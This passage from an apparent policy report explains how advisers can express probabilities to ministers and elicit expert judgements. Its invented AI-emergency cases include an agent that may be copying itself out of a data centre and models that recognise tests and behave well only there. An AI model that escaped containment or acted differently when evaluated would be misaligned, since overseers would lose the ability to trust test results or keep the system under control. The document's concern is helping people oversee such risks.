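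Kent also told readers to consider the chance that the opposite of each estimate was true. If analysts were almost certain that Fidel Castro would *not* try to shoot down an American spy plane, there was still perhaps a 5% chance that he would. An adviser who is "almost certain" that an AI agent has not escaped should also mention the 5% chance that it has, since the minister may have to act on that possibility.

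Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the distinctions, however carefully analysts drew them. Kent admitted the second point was true, and deplored it. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for nagging his colleagues one at a time.

His story concerned only one phrase and one board. For the larger study in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark sent a questionnaire to American intelligence offices and to policy staff in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The 240 analysts and 63 policy officers who replied gave each of 41 expressions a probability from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, or marked it as impossible to quantify. Wark counted a consensus on an expression when at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most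 common one.

Only 16 of the 41 expressions passed, including "probably" and "unlikely". "Could", "might" and "possibly" failed, as did Kent's phrase "serious possibility", for which answers ranged from about 25% to 95%. Even among the expressions that passed, readers tended to give lower numbers than writers did. For "highly likely", for example, the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers.

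Words for quantity were less clear than words for probability. Two-fifths of respondents refused to define "many", and the most common answer from the rest was anything from 10 to 1,000. If an adviser tells a minister that an AI agent has reached "many" servers, she learns very little about the number.

Wark acknowledged that he had run the survey informally, and that people who disliked putting numbers on words had probably not replied. Their absence would make agreement look stronger than it was. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described a smaller test with similar results in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Researchers asked 23 NATO officers who regularly read intelligence reports to put percentages on sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. The officers broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the other phrases.

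### The British and American scales

The British and American governments now both have the kind of table that Kent wanted. Britain's comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for government analysts. The American one is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The table below compares the scale in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) with the one in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The British figures are approximate.

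| UK term | UK range | US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | No separate term | |
| No term | | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
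| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The widest gap concerns "unlikely". If British and American analysts studied the same AI incident and both put the chance of a second attack at 40%, the British would call it a "realistic possibility" and the Americans would call it "unlikely". A minister who saw both papers would think the allies disagreed. The analysts could prevent this by exchanging the percentages.

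"Realistic possibility" breaks Kent's rule against modifying the word "possible", and a reader who hasn't seen the table that defines it could take it to mean 10% or 60%. In February 2020 SAGE's modellers used a similar phrase, "realistic probability", which is on neither scale, when they warned that Covid-19 might already be spreading in Britain. PHIA's common standards now require analysts to explain any probability wording that doesn't come from the yardstick.

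The meaning of "highly likely" has also shifted. Kent listed it as a synonym for "almost certain", which would put it at 87% or more. Wark's respondents put it between 75% and 95%, and it now means 80–90% on the British scale. The American scale leaves it out but includes "very likely" and "highly probable".

Both systems keep analytic confidence separate from probability. PHIA has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their sources, how rigorously they examined them, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Analysts then explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where they can, how to reduce it. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. For example, most people would not know whether to worry if they read "We have low confidence that the agent is likely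 to spread."

### What "highly likely" meant in November 2026

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) annual review, published on 3 November 2026, included a forecast about ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files or systems and demand payment. According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on UK critical national infrastructure by 2028. The outlet added that the forecast was not evidence that such an attack had already happened.

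The NCSC released a new assessment of AI threats alongside the 2026 review, and it probably used the British yardstick. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which the agency published in May 2025, states that the yardstick was used for every judgement and prediction. If the new assessment followed the same practice, "highly likely" meant a chance of about 80–90%.

The wording appeared without its numerical range and changed as others repeated it. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade body for British technology companies, changed "highly likely" to "likely", which means 55–75% on the yardstick. This raised the implied chance of no such attack from 10–20% to 25–45%. The agency's own press headline, in NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), gave no probability and described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The News International's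 *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* kept "highly likely" in its text but changed the deadline to "before 2028".

The deadline matters more than it seems to. "Before 2028" left about 14 months from the day of publication. "By 2028" can mean the same thing, but many readers would take it to include all of 2028, which left about 26 months. If the chance of at least one such attack over 26 months is 85%, and the risk is the same every month, the chance over the first 14 months is only about 64%. Someone who believed this would use the yardstick's term "highly likely" for an attack by the later deadline, but only "likely" for one by the earlier deadline. The difference is larger if the risk grows as AI improves.

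The event needs defining too. Malware might count as AI-powered if a criminal used a chatbot to write it, or only if it consults an AI model while it runs. A failed attack might or might not count. One successful attack on a small water company would make the forecast true, but a hospital manager who read the headline might have thought it was about her own hospital. A version that everyone could check later might read: "There is an 80–90% probability that, by 31 December 2028, at least one ransomware attack using malware that consults an AI model while it runs will interrupt an essential service in the UK." That may not be exactly what the agency meant, and readers could not tell from the sentence in the news.

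A cautious word can also mislead in the other direction. In its May 2025 assessment, NCSC judged fully automated, advanced cyberattacks "unlikely" before the end of its forecast period in 2027. A department that heard "unlikely" and made no plans would have ignored what the yardstick defines as a 25–35% chance.

### What readers make of words and numbers

The officials in Wark's survey defined phrases. Later researchers wanted to know how readers interpret the phrases in a report when they already have the official definitions.

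The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, also has a fixed scale, on which "very likely" means a chance above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. For both high and low probabilities, the answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers did better when the sentence included the numerical range as well as the phrase. Budescu and other colleagues repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern.

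The numbers the volunteers gave also varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Readers can interpret a vague phrase to fit what they already believe. In an AI emergency, a minister who thinks the danger is exaggerated and one who has worried about it for years could both take "realistic possibility" as confirming their view.

Where the definition appears also matters. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested four formats on 924 people online, using the US intelligence community's scale of probability phrases. One group read sentences with the range in brackets, such as "very unlikely (5–20%)". A second could click to open the full table, a third could see the range by hovering over the phrase, and a fourth had no definitions. Readers' answers matched the official scale 32% of the time without definitions and 66% of the time with the range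 in brackets. The link and the pop-up made little difference, presumably because few people stop mid-sentence to look things up.

This is the most useful result for anyone drafting a briefing, because printing the range adds only a few characters. Even with the range printed, though, a third of the answers fell outside it. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and officials who use the scale every week may do better. But ministers don't use it that often, and neither do the journalists and regional officials who repeat what ministers tell them.

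The wording of a probability can also influence the reader's decision. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The directionality of verbal probability expressions*, described a medical treatment to people and asked whether a patient should try it. Most recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" that it would help, but most did not when they read that its success was "quite uncertain". Readers asked to convert the two phrases into numbers gave similar probabilities. The first phrase draws attention to success and the second to failure. An adviser who tells a minister that there is "some possibility" that an agent has escaped, or that it is "doubtful", may therefore be recommending an action without intending to. A percentage is less likely to do this, but "a 15% chance of escape" and "an 85% chance that it is contained" can still leave different impressions, so a careful adviser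 gives both.

Readers also mix up probability and confidence, as the American rule assumes. Irwin and Mandel (2023), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 working intelligence analysts in the first. Both the analysts and the other participants confused the two ideas, although the analysts' profession defines them separately. Most participants in both groups thought numbers more informative than words, but the analysts were about evenly divided over which they preferred. If professional analysts confuse the terms, a minister probably will too. When AISI's scientists told the prime minister in November 2026 that they were "highly uncertain", they could have meant that the probability was low, that the evidence was weak, or both.

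### Trust, and what happens when experts disagree

Advisers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that leaders or the public will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 participants, that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. One ran on the BBC News website. Participants read about subjects such as unemployment, immigration and global warming. Some saw only a figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a remark that the true value might be somewhat higher or lower.

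Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the people who produced them fell only slightly. The verbal remark caused most of the drop, and the range caused little or none. One explanation is that a range suggests somebody has measured the uncertainty, whereas "it could be higher or lower" sounds like an excuse. The experiments used published statistics, which people could read without fear, so they are weaker evidence about forecasts made in an emergency, when people are frightened and an adviser may have to revise the number the next morning.

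Audiences seem to respond worse to disagreement between experts than to other kinds of uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed earlier experiments in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* and found that error ranges and probabilities tended to have neutral or positive effects on audiences, while open disagreement among scientists tended to have negative ones. In *Conflict Aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people preferred two vague sources to two precise ones that contradicted each other, and thought the conflicting sources less credible.

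This creates a difficulty for a body such as SAGE, whose guidance requires it to report dissent. Advisers could keep the minister's trust by agreeing on something vague, roughly as the vaccine committee did in 1976. But a minister can make use of a disagreement, because she can ask both sides to explain it and send someone to check the disputed log entry. The experiments on disagreement mostly used students and members of the public, who could do neither. In a confidential briefing, hiding a tenfold disagreement would probably do much more harm than the loss of trust from admitting it. Advisers can reduce that loss by explaining the reason for the disagreement when they report it.

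### Effects on decisions

Understanding a probability is only useful if it improves the decision. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, studied this with national security professionals, who resemble the people in a crisis meeting much more than online volunteers do. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a drone strike or a hostage rescue. Some saw the chances of success in words and others in numbers. They rated their support for going ahead and for gathering more information first.

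In the experiment, people who saw numbers were less willing to support the risky operation and keener to learn more before deciding. Many officials had feared the opposite, that numbers would make leaders overconfident and quick to act.

It is unclear how this would apply to an AI emergency. Approving a drone strike is plainly riskier than postponing it, but shutting down a data centre and leaving it running are both risky. Asking for more information could even do harm if the delay gives the AI agent time to finish copying itself. An adviser who gives a probability should therefore also explain the risks of waiting, so that officials don't assume that asking for more evidence is harmless.

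In the same work, when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, those who used numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, and the effect was greatest among the least accurate. Numbers seem to help the person who receives an estimate more than the person who makes it. This is a reason to train advisers in estimation before an emergency and to use a structured procedure to obtain their judgements.

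These experiments did not reproduce much of what makes an emergency difficult. None made people decide within minutes after a night without sleep. A tired minister might well remember "15%" and forget the sentence about weak evidence, but that is a guess. The officials who took part were analysts, officers and policy staff, not cabinet ministers. None of the experiments used a warning about an AI system, and the newest dates from 2023. Experiments with both professionals and the public have repeatedly found that readers interpret the same phrase very differently, so this very likely holds in a crisis too. The findings on trust and on decisions are less certain to hold.

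### The charge of false precision

British analysts use words because, in PHIA's view, percentages would make judgements look more exact than they are, as most intelligence doesn't come from quantitative data. Many AI experts would have the same worry. If an engineer who has seen half the logs of an agent unlike any before it gives a probability of 15%, officials may assume that someone calculated the figure when nobody did.

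People who brief leaders for a living make a practical version of this complaint. One argued in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that the best intelligence work is often a quick email or phone call, which rarely suits a seven-point scale. The writer had sat through debates about whether an event was "likely" or "very likely" and thought "likely" would have been enough.

If the minister would do the same thing at 60% and at 90%, her advisers should stop arguing about the number and send the email. But the difference mattered in the invented case in the first section. Shutting down at once and waiting for the logs had the same average cost if a copy, supposing the agent was making one, had about a 12% chance of finishing by 18:00. The British term "highly unlikely" covers 10% to 20%, but the minister should wait at 10% and shut the data centre down at 20%. An adviser who gave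 her only the official phrase would have followed the standard correctly without telling her whether the chance was above or below 12%.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether people's finer distinctions contain real information. They rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events into broad categories like those that intelligence agencies use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, which is evidence that the extra detail was informative. However, the forecasters had answered many questions in a long tournament, and an adviser facing an unprecedented AI incident may not be able to tell 12% from 15%. Anyone using such an estimate should check how far it could move before treating that difference as meaningful.

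Words are no more precise than rough numbers, and they can hide disagreement, as they did on Kent's board and the vaccine committee of 1976. People can usefully challenge a rough number by asking "Why not 40%?", but few know how to challenge "a serious possibility". Experts can answer the charge of false precision by giving the number, calling it a judgement, and stating how weak the evidence is. If they can't agree on one number, they can give a range.

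### A model briefing statement

A statement for the minister in the invented case, using the figures from the first section, might read:

> There is about a 3% chance that a complete copy of the agent will exist outside the data centre by 18:00 today, and a 97% chance that it will not. We put the chance that the agent is copying itself at 15%. If it is, we put the chance that the copy finishes by 18:00 at 20%. These figures are our judgement, and we have low confidence in them because a third of the logs are missing and the agent may have altered the rest. Most of us think the file is test data, because its size matches the data the agent was using. Two of us put the chance of copying nearer 40%, because they read one log entry as a completed transfer. If they are right, a copy may already be outside. If we find a second destination in the missing logs, we would raise the 15% to about 70%,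 and the 3% to about 14%. We will report again at 18:00, or as soon as we find such an entry.

The opening sentence names an event that somebody could later check, and a time by which to check it. In the first section, the advisers said only that there was a 15% chance the agent was copying itself. A minister in a hurry could easily have taken that to mean a 15% chance of escape by evening, which is five times too high.

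Confidence is stated in its own sentences, as the American standard requires. ODNI also asks analysts to include indicators where appropriate, such as the second destination in the last paragraph.

The statement leaves out the yardstick's words, although an adviser who has to use them can put them in brackets after the numbers. The British term for a 3% chance is "remote chance". If the minister had heard only that phrase, he or she might have decided to wait, even though a 3% chance of an escaped copy was enough to justify the shutdown on the costs given in the first section.

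## Methods for reaching a judgement quickly

In the first invented case, a 3% chance of an escaped copy was enough to justify shutting down a data centre, although many ministers would think that risk too small to close anything. The case for shutting it down comes from a rule that weather researchers have studied for about a century and that an official can apply by hand.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

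Suppose a road authority hears in the afternoon that ice may form overnight. Spreading salt costs the same whether or not ice forms. Leaving the road alone costs nothing on a mild night and a great deal on a freezing one. *Predictability and economic value*, which uses ice on a road as one of its examples, traces the analysis of such choices back to Ångström in 1922. The authority should spread salt if the probability of ice is higher than the cost of salting divided by the loss that salting would prevent. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, people should take it when the chance of harm is above 10%, as Palmer and Richardson explain in *Decisions, decisions…!*

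In a second invented case, two thousand companies use an AI service to run their computer networks, and a security researcher reports that an attacker may have gained control of it. Taking the service offline for a week to inspect and rebuild it would cost £20 million. If there is an attacker and the service stays online, the damage will reach £400 million. Dividing £20 million by £400 million gives 5%, so the government should order the service offline if the chance of an attacker is above 5%. The government's advisers put the chance at 4%. Keeping the service online would then cost £16 million on average (4% of £400 million), £4 million less than taking it offline, so the government leaves it running.

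The rule uses the loss that the precaution would *prevent*, which may be much smaller than the total loss. If the attacker has already stolen half of what there is to steal, going offline might save only £200 million, and the threshold rises to 10%. Some losses, such as cancelled hospital appointments, have no price, so the minister has to decide how much weight to give them.

A low threshold produces many false alarms. If a government closed services whenever the chance of an attacker was just over 5%, about 19 in 20 closures would be unnecessary, and companies might be slow to obey the next order. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled weather warnings that people obey less often after false alarms, and found that forecasters could do better with a threshold above the one the simple rule gives. This effect matters more for warnings that a government issues every month than for an emergency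 that may happen once in a minister's career.

### What a test adds

The government's testers can examine the service in three hours. From earlier trials they know that their test is positive for 80% of services that an attacker controls, and also, wrongly, for 10% of services that are sound. If 1,000 services were in this position, each with a 4% chance of an attacker, the results would look like this:

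| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker in control | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| No attacker | 96 | 864 | 960 |
| Total | 128 | 872 | 1,000 |

If the test is positive, the chance that an attacker is present is 32 in 128, or 25%. A minister who had heard only that the test catches 80% of attackers might have guessed 80%. Most positive results are false because far more services are sound than compromised. But 25% is five times the threshold, so the service should go offline. If the test is negative, the chance is 8 in 872, or about 0.9%, so the service should stay online.

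The table uses Bayes' rule, which is quicker to apply with odds, and an adviser can then do the calculation in her head during a meeting. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24. A positive result is eight times as common when there is an attacker as when there isn't (80% against 10%), so the odds become 8 to 24, or 1 to 3, which is the same 25% as before.

To find out what the test is worth, she adds up the costs of the hits, false alarms and misses, as CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, does for forecasts. The 128 hits and false alarms cost £20 million each, and the 8 missed attackers cost £400 million each. The average cost across 1,000 services is about £5.8 million, compared with £16 million without the test.

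A test is only worth waiting for if its result could change the decision. If the advisers had started at 30%, even a negative result would have left the chance at nearly 9%. The service would have had to go offline either way, so the three hours spent waiting for the test would have been wasted.

### Waiting, pausing and closing

Suppose a second customer reports the same fault, the advisers raise their estimate to 10%, and the testers now say they need a full day. Since 10% is above the threshold, the rule favours taking the service offline for the week. But the rule compares only two options, and the minister has at least two more. She can leave the service running during the test, or pause it for a day, at a cost of £3 million, and extend the closure to a week only if the test is positive.

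The best choice depends on how much damage an attacker would do during that day. These are the average costs if the damage is £20 million and if it is £100 million:

| Option | £20 million in the first day | £100 million in the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it running, no test | £40.0 million | £40.0 million |
| Take it offline for a week now | £20.0 million | £20.0 million |
| Test while it runs | £13.0 million | £19.4 million |
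| Pause for a day and test | £13.9 million | £13.9 million |

Keeping the service running during the test is slightly cheaper than pausing it if the attacker is slow, but pausing is clearly better if the attacker is fast. The costs are equal when the first day's damage is about £31 million. Taking the service offline for the full week is never the best choice here, although it was the obvious one when the minister had only two options.

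She should ask for the calculation to be redone before agreeing to a second day of waiting. If the number of affected customers doubles every six hours, it will be 16 times as large after a day, so the second day does far more harm than the first. It will often produce less evidence too, because the testers will already have done the most revealing checks.

A pause works because it can be lifted later, whereas some harms can't be reversed. Companies sometimes publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 independent experts, points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release. Suppose testers suspect on Tuesday that a model could help amateurs make a weapon, and the company plans to publish it on Wednesday. Getting the release postponed loses a week,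 but it lets the government wait for evidence before deciding. If the government lets the release go ahead and the suspicion proves right, it can't get the model back.

That argument depends on better evidence arriving soon. If none is coming, a pause only delays the same decision. Precautions can also be irreversible. Deleting a suspect model, for example, would destroy the best record of what it did, whereas disconnecting it and keeping a sealed copy would prevent most of the same harm. An order to close a service temporarily should expire on a fixed day unless the minister renews it, because customers may leave if there is no end date.

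Irreversibility can also be used to justify almost anything. If the possible loss were £1 trillion, the rule would support spending £20 million at a probability of 1 in 50,000. No expert can distinguish that from 1 in 5 million, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess. A minister would do better to look for cheap, reversible steps than to argue about the guess.

### Asking experts in a structured way

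All these calculations began with a probability that somebody had to supply. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get such probabilities from several people and combine them. It goes roughly as follows.

1. The organiser writes a question that has only one possible reading.
2. Each expert answers alone, with a best estimate, a range and a reason.
3. The organiser shows everyone the answers, and the group discusses the reasons for the differences.
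4. Each expert answers again, alone.
5. The organiser combines the second set of answers and keeps the individual ones on file.

The vaccine advisers of 1976 did only the discussion, which is how a tenfold disagreement went unnoticed.

The first step, writing the question, is easy to get wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs large forecasting studies, asked a panel of AI experts to predict what share of the panel would later pick each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress. FRI first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, but an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected a third of her colleagues to disagree, would have answered 67% for that scenario. Readers noticed the mistake and FRI corrected it, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. Professional forecasters made this mistake with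 months to prepare, and a tired secretariat could make it too, so somebody who didn't write the question should read it before it goes out.

Three well-known methods arrange the steps differently.

| Method | How experts exchange views | How the organiser combines the answers | Difficulty in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymously and in writing, over several rounds | Usually a median of the last round | Rounds take time, and people may drift to the middle without a new reason |
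| Cooke's method | Often a discussion first, then private answers | Experts who do better on test questions count for more | Somebody must prepare good test questions beforehand |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Private answers, an open discussion, then private answers again | Usually a plain average | A confident speaker can sway the discussion |

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi during the Cold War. Its anonymity protects a junior engineer who disagrees with a famous professor.

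In Cooke's method, also known as the Classical Model, the experts first answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows, giving a range for each. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, scores the experts on statistical accuracy, meaning whether the true answers fall inside their ranges as often as they should, and on information, meaning how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores. Suppose Anna scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, while Ben, who gives narrow ranges that are usually wrong, scores 0.01 and 2. Their products are 0.5 and 0.02, so Anna gets 96% of the weight. If she puts the chance of an attack at 10% and he puts it at 40%, the combined answer is about 11%. A plain average would be 25%, which would change the decision only if the threshold for acting lay between 11%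 and 25%.

IDEA is probably the easiest of the three to run in an afternoon. A group of five or six could finish it in the two hours that SAGE's experts may have between meetings, if the organiser has prepared the question and the experts have already read the evidence.

### Montserrat

The best-known use of elicitation in a live emergency began on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, where a volcano started erupting in July 1995. The eruption killed 21 people, forced residents out of about 60% of the island and reduced the population from 11,000 to about 4,000, according to *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009).

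In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe moved more than 70,000 people away from a volcano for months while scientists quarrelled in public about what it would do. The feared eruption never came. Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, says that this experience prompted the use of a formal procedure, based on Cooke's method, for advising the authorities on nearby Montserrat.

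In December 1997 the scientists met in Antigua to consider several questions, including how much longer the eruption on Montserrat would last. They first went over the evidence together. Worldwide, 167 eruptions of the same type had lasted five years on average, and others in the Caribbean had lasted two to four years. Then each scientist answered individually, and the organisers weighted the answers by how well each scientist had done on test questions. When the answers were far apart, the group discussed the question again, and sometimes found that somebody had misunderstood it. *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat* (Baxter, Woo and Pomonis, 1998) used the results to estimate the probability of deaths in different scenarios for the governments of Montserrat and the UK. *Risk assessment case history* describes later rounds, in which the scientists typically forecast the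 next 12 months and analysts fed the forecasts into simulations of the danger to each person and to the island as a whole.

The hardest question was about an eruption 100 times as intense as any so far. The scientists knew of none that size on Montserrat in about the past 30,000 years, and many doubted that this volcano could produce one. They still would not rule it out, because a volcano's first very large eruption has no precedent at that volcano.

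The volcano went on erupting, with breaks, until 2010. The eruption lasted about three times as long as the worldwide average the scientists had started from, so even 167 past cases were a poor guide to this one. Nobody can say how many lives elicitation saved, because there was no comparable eruption where officials did without it. But it gave two governments numbers they could compare and a record of how the experts had reached them. The panel also had years to get used to the procedure, whereas an AI emergency might be over in a weekend.

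### When experts split into two camps

Suppose nine experts consider the AI service in the example, where the threshold is 5%. Five think the strange behaviour is a software fault and put the chance of an attacker at 1%. The other four recognise a technique they have seen before and say 40%. The mean is 18%, which is above the threshold for taking the service offline, but the median is 1%, which is below it. If one of the five changes her estimate to 40%, the median also rises to 40%. A minister who received only the median would think the danger had increased greatly, when only one expert had changed her mind.

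The mean, 18%, has some merit here. If the minister cannot tell which camp is right, she faces a four in nine chance that the answer is 40%, a serious risk that the mean reflects. But, as with the disputed log entry in the first case, she also needs to hear why the experts disagree.

Discussion may not resolve disagreements. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts). The institute introduced the results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Participants had argued for months, with prizes for persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

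It can help to ask experts who disagree, in advance, what evidence would change their minds. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by an organisation that tests AI systems, did this with experts and superforecasters for the possibility of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert would put the probability of that acceleration at 20.5% and the median superforecaster at 18%. Both groups agreed that a superhuman score on a set of day-long tasks would change their estimates little, because many of them expected it anyway. An adviser with one day left for testing could use answers like these to decide which test to run.

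### Why AI strains these methods

The volcanologists on Montserrat had records of 167 earlier eruptions, while AI advisers may have only three or four incidents that resemble theirs. The shortage of similar cases also makes Cooke's method difficult to use. An organiser can test volcanologists with questions about other volcanoes, but it is unclear which questions would identify good judges of a runaway agent. Questions about last year's AI incidents might work, unless the experts have all read the reports.

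Experts on AI also tend to rely on the same sources. If nine people make independent errors, the typical error of their average is a third of one person's. If their errors are correlated at 0.5, because they have all read the same company's logs and the same few papers, the typical error of the average is still about three-quarters of one person's. Agreement among nine such experts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Adding one engineer with access to different logs may improve the estimate more than adding five more professors.

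Test results are the most serious difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often. In the earlier example of the AI service, suppose there is a 10% chance that the model itself is misbehaving. If the test catches 80% of misbehaving models, a negative result lowers the chance to 2.4%, and the service can stay up. If half of the models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, it catches only 40%. A negative result then leaves the chance at 6.9%, and the service should go offline. The minister would see the same result in both cases, so she needs to ask how the testers know their error rates.

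The report calls the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The report is mainly about policy over months and years, but a minister faces the same dilemma on a smaller scale when half the logs are missing. A precaution that expires in 24 hours avoids much of the dilemma because a bad measure has little time to become entrenched.

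Published assessments also go out of date quickly. The 2026 edition covered evidence from before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. An adviser who quotes it in an emergency should mention that cutoff date.

### How well forecasters have predicted AI

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that the tournament's two groups of forecasters had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

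| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts gave these results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Events with a 9.7% probability should happen about one time in ten, so one such surprise would mean little. Four in the same direction are more worrying, although they aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models led to all of them.

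The forecasters expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across the questions that FRI could check, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The median forecast was far more accurate than the typical individual's, by about one standard deviation, which is good evidence for asking several people. But the median was no more accurate than a simple computer rule that continued the existing trend. An adviser could therefore draw the trend line first and then ask the experts why this case should differ.

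The pattern continued with a newer panel, whose median expert expected in late 2025 that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026). A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still much too low, but the jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

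The advice a government gets depends on which experts it asks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A minister who calls one distinguished scientist therefore hears one forecast from a wide range. She also can't choose between camps by their track records, because in the 2022 tournament people's short-term accuracy had almost no relation to how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long term.

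These questions concerned test scores years ahead, not whether an agent will finish copying itself by six o'clock, so the habit of underestimating progress may not carry over to an incident. That habit is still a good reason to be suspicious when an expert says that a system couldn't possibly do something yet.

### Advisers' own use of AI

Advisers short of time will be tempted to ask an AI system for help. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers addressed this in a December 2025 statement, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025). According to PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management*, they wanted a technical assessment of the risks, an inventory of the tools that agencies already use, and a comparison with other ways of doing the same job. They also recommended keeping people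 at the centre of decisions and training staff with both AI and non-AI tools. The evidence review behind the statement, SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), found that AI does best at well-defined tasks with a lot of data, such as assessing damage from satellite images, and is less suited to new kinds of crisis and to moral trade-offs. Language models can also invent plausible falsehoods and leave out extreme scenarios, and people who rely on them too much may stop thinking critically. In an AI emergency, a language model could reasonably sort a million lines of logs for an engineer to check, but it shouldn't count as one of the experts. Before using it for the logs, the engineer should find out whether it is a version of the model under investigation.

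## Civil advisory bodies and their powers

A government can use these methods only if someone already has the job of using them and can get the evidence. In the invented case of the escaping agent, the company called AISI after 80 minutes and let two specialists read its logs. No AI-specific British law required it to do either. The European Union has gone furthest in giving officials a legal right to such evidence, but its procedure has no timetable for decisions needed within hours.

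### United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute would probably be the first British public body to examine the evidence. It is a research organisation whose job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its staff test leading models before and after release and study whether AI systems can copy themselves and evade attempts to control them, which is close to what the minister in the invented case needed to know. In June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The government promised another £120 million in the October budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

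The institute's remit is narrower than AI emergencies in general. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they directed it towards threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, as described in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. An agent that breaks into other computers is clearly within that remit, but a payment system that stops because of a faulty AI component fits less well, and the people who best understand the failure might work for the bank or its regulator.

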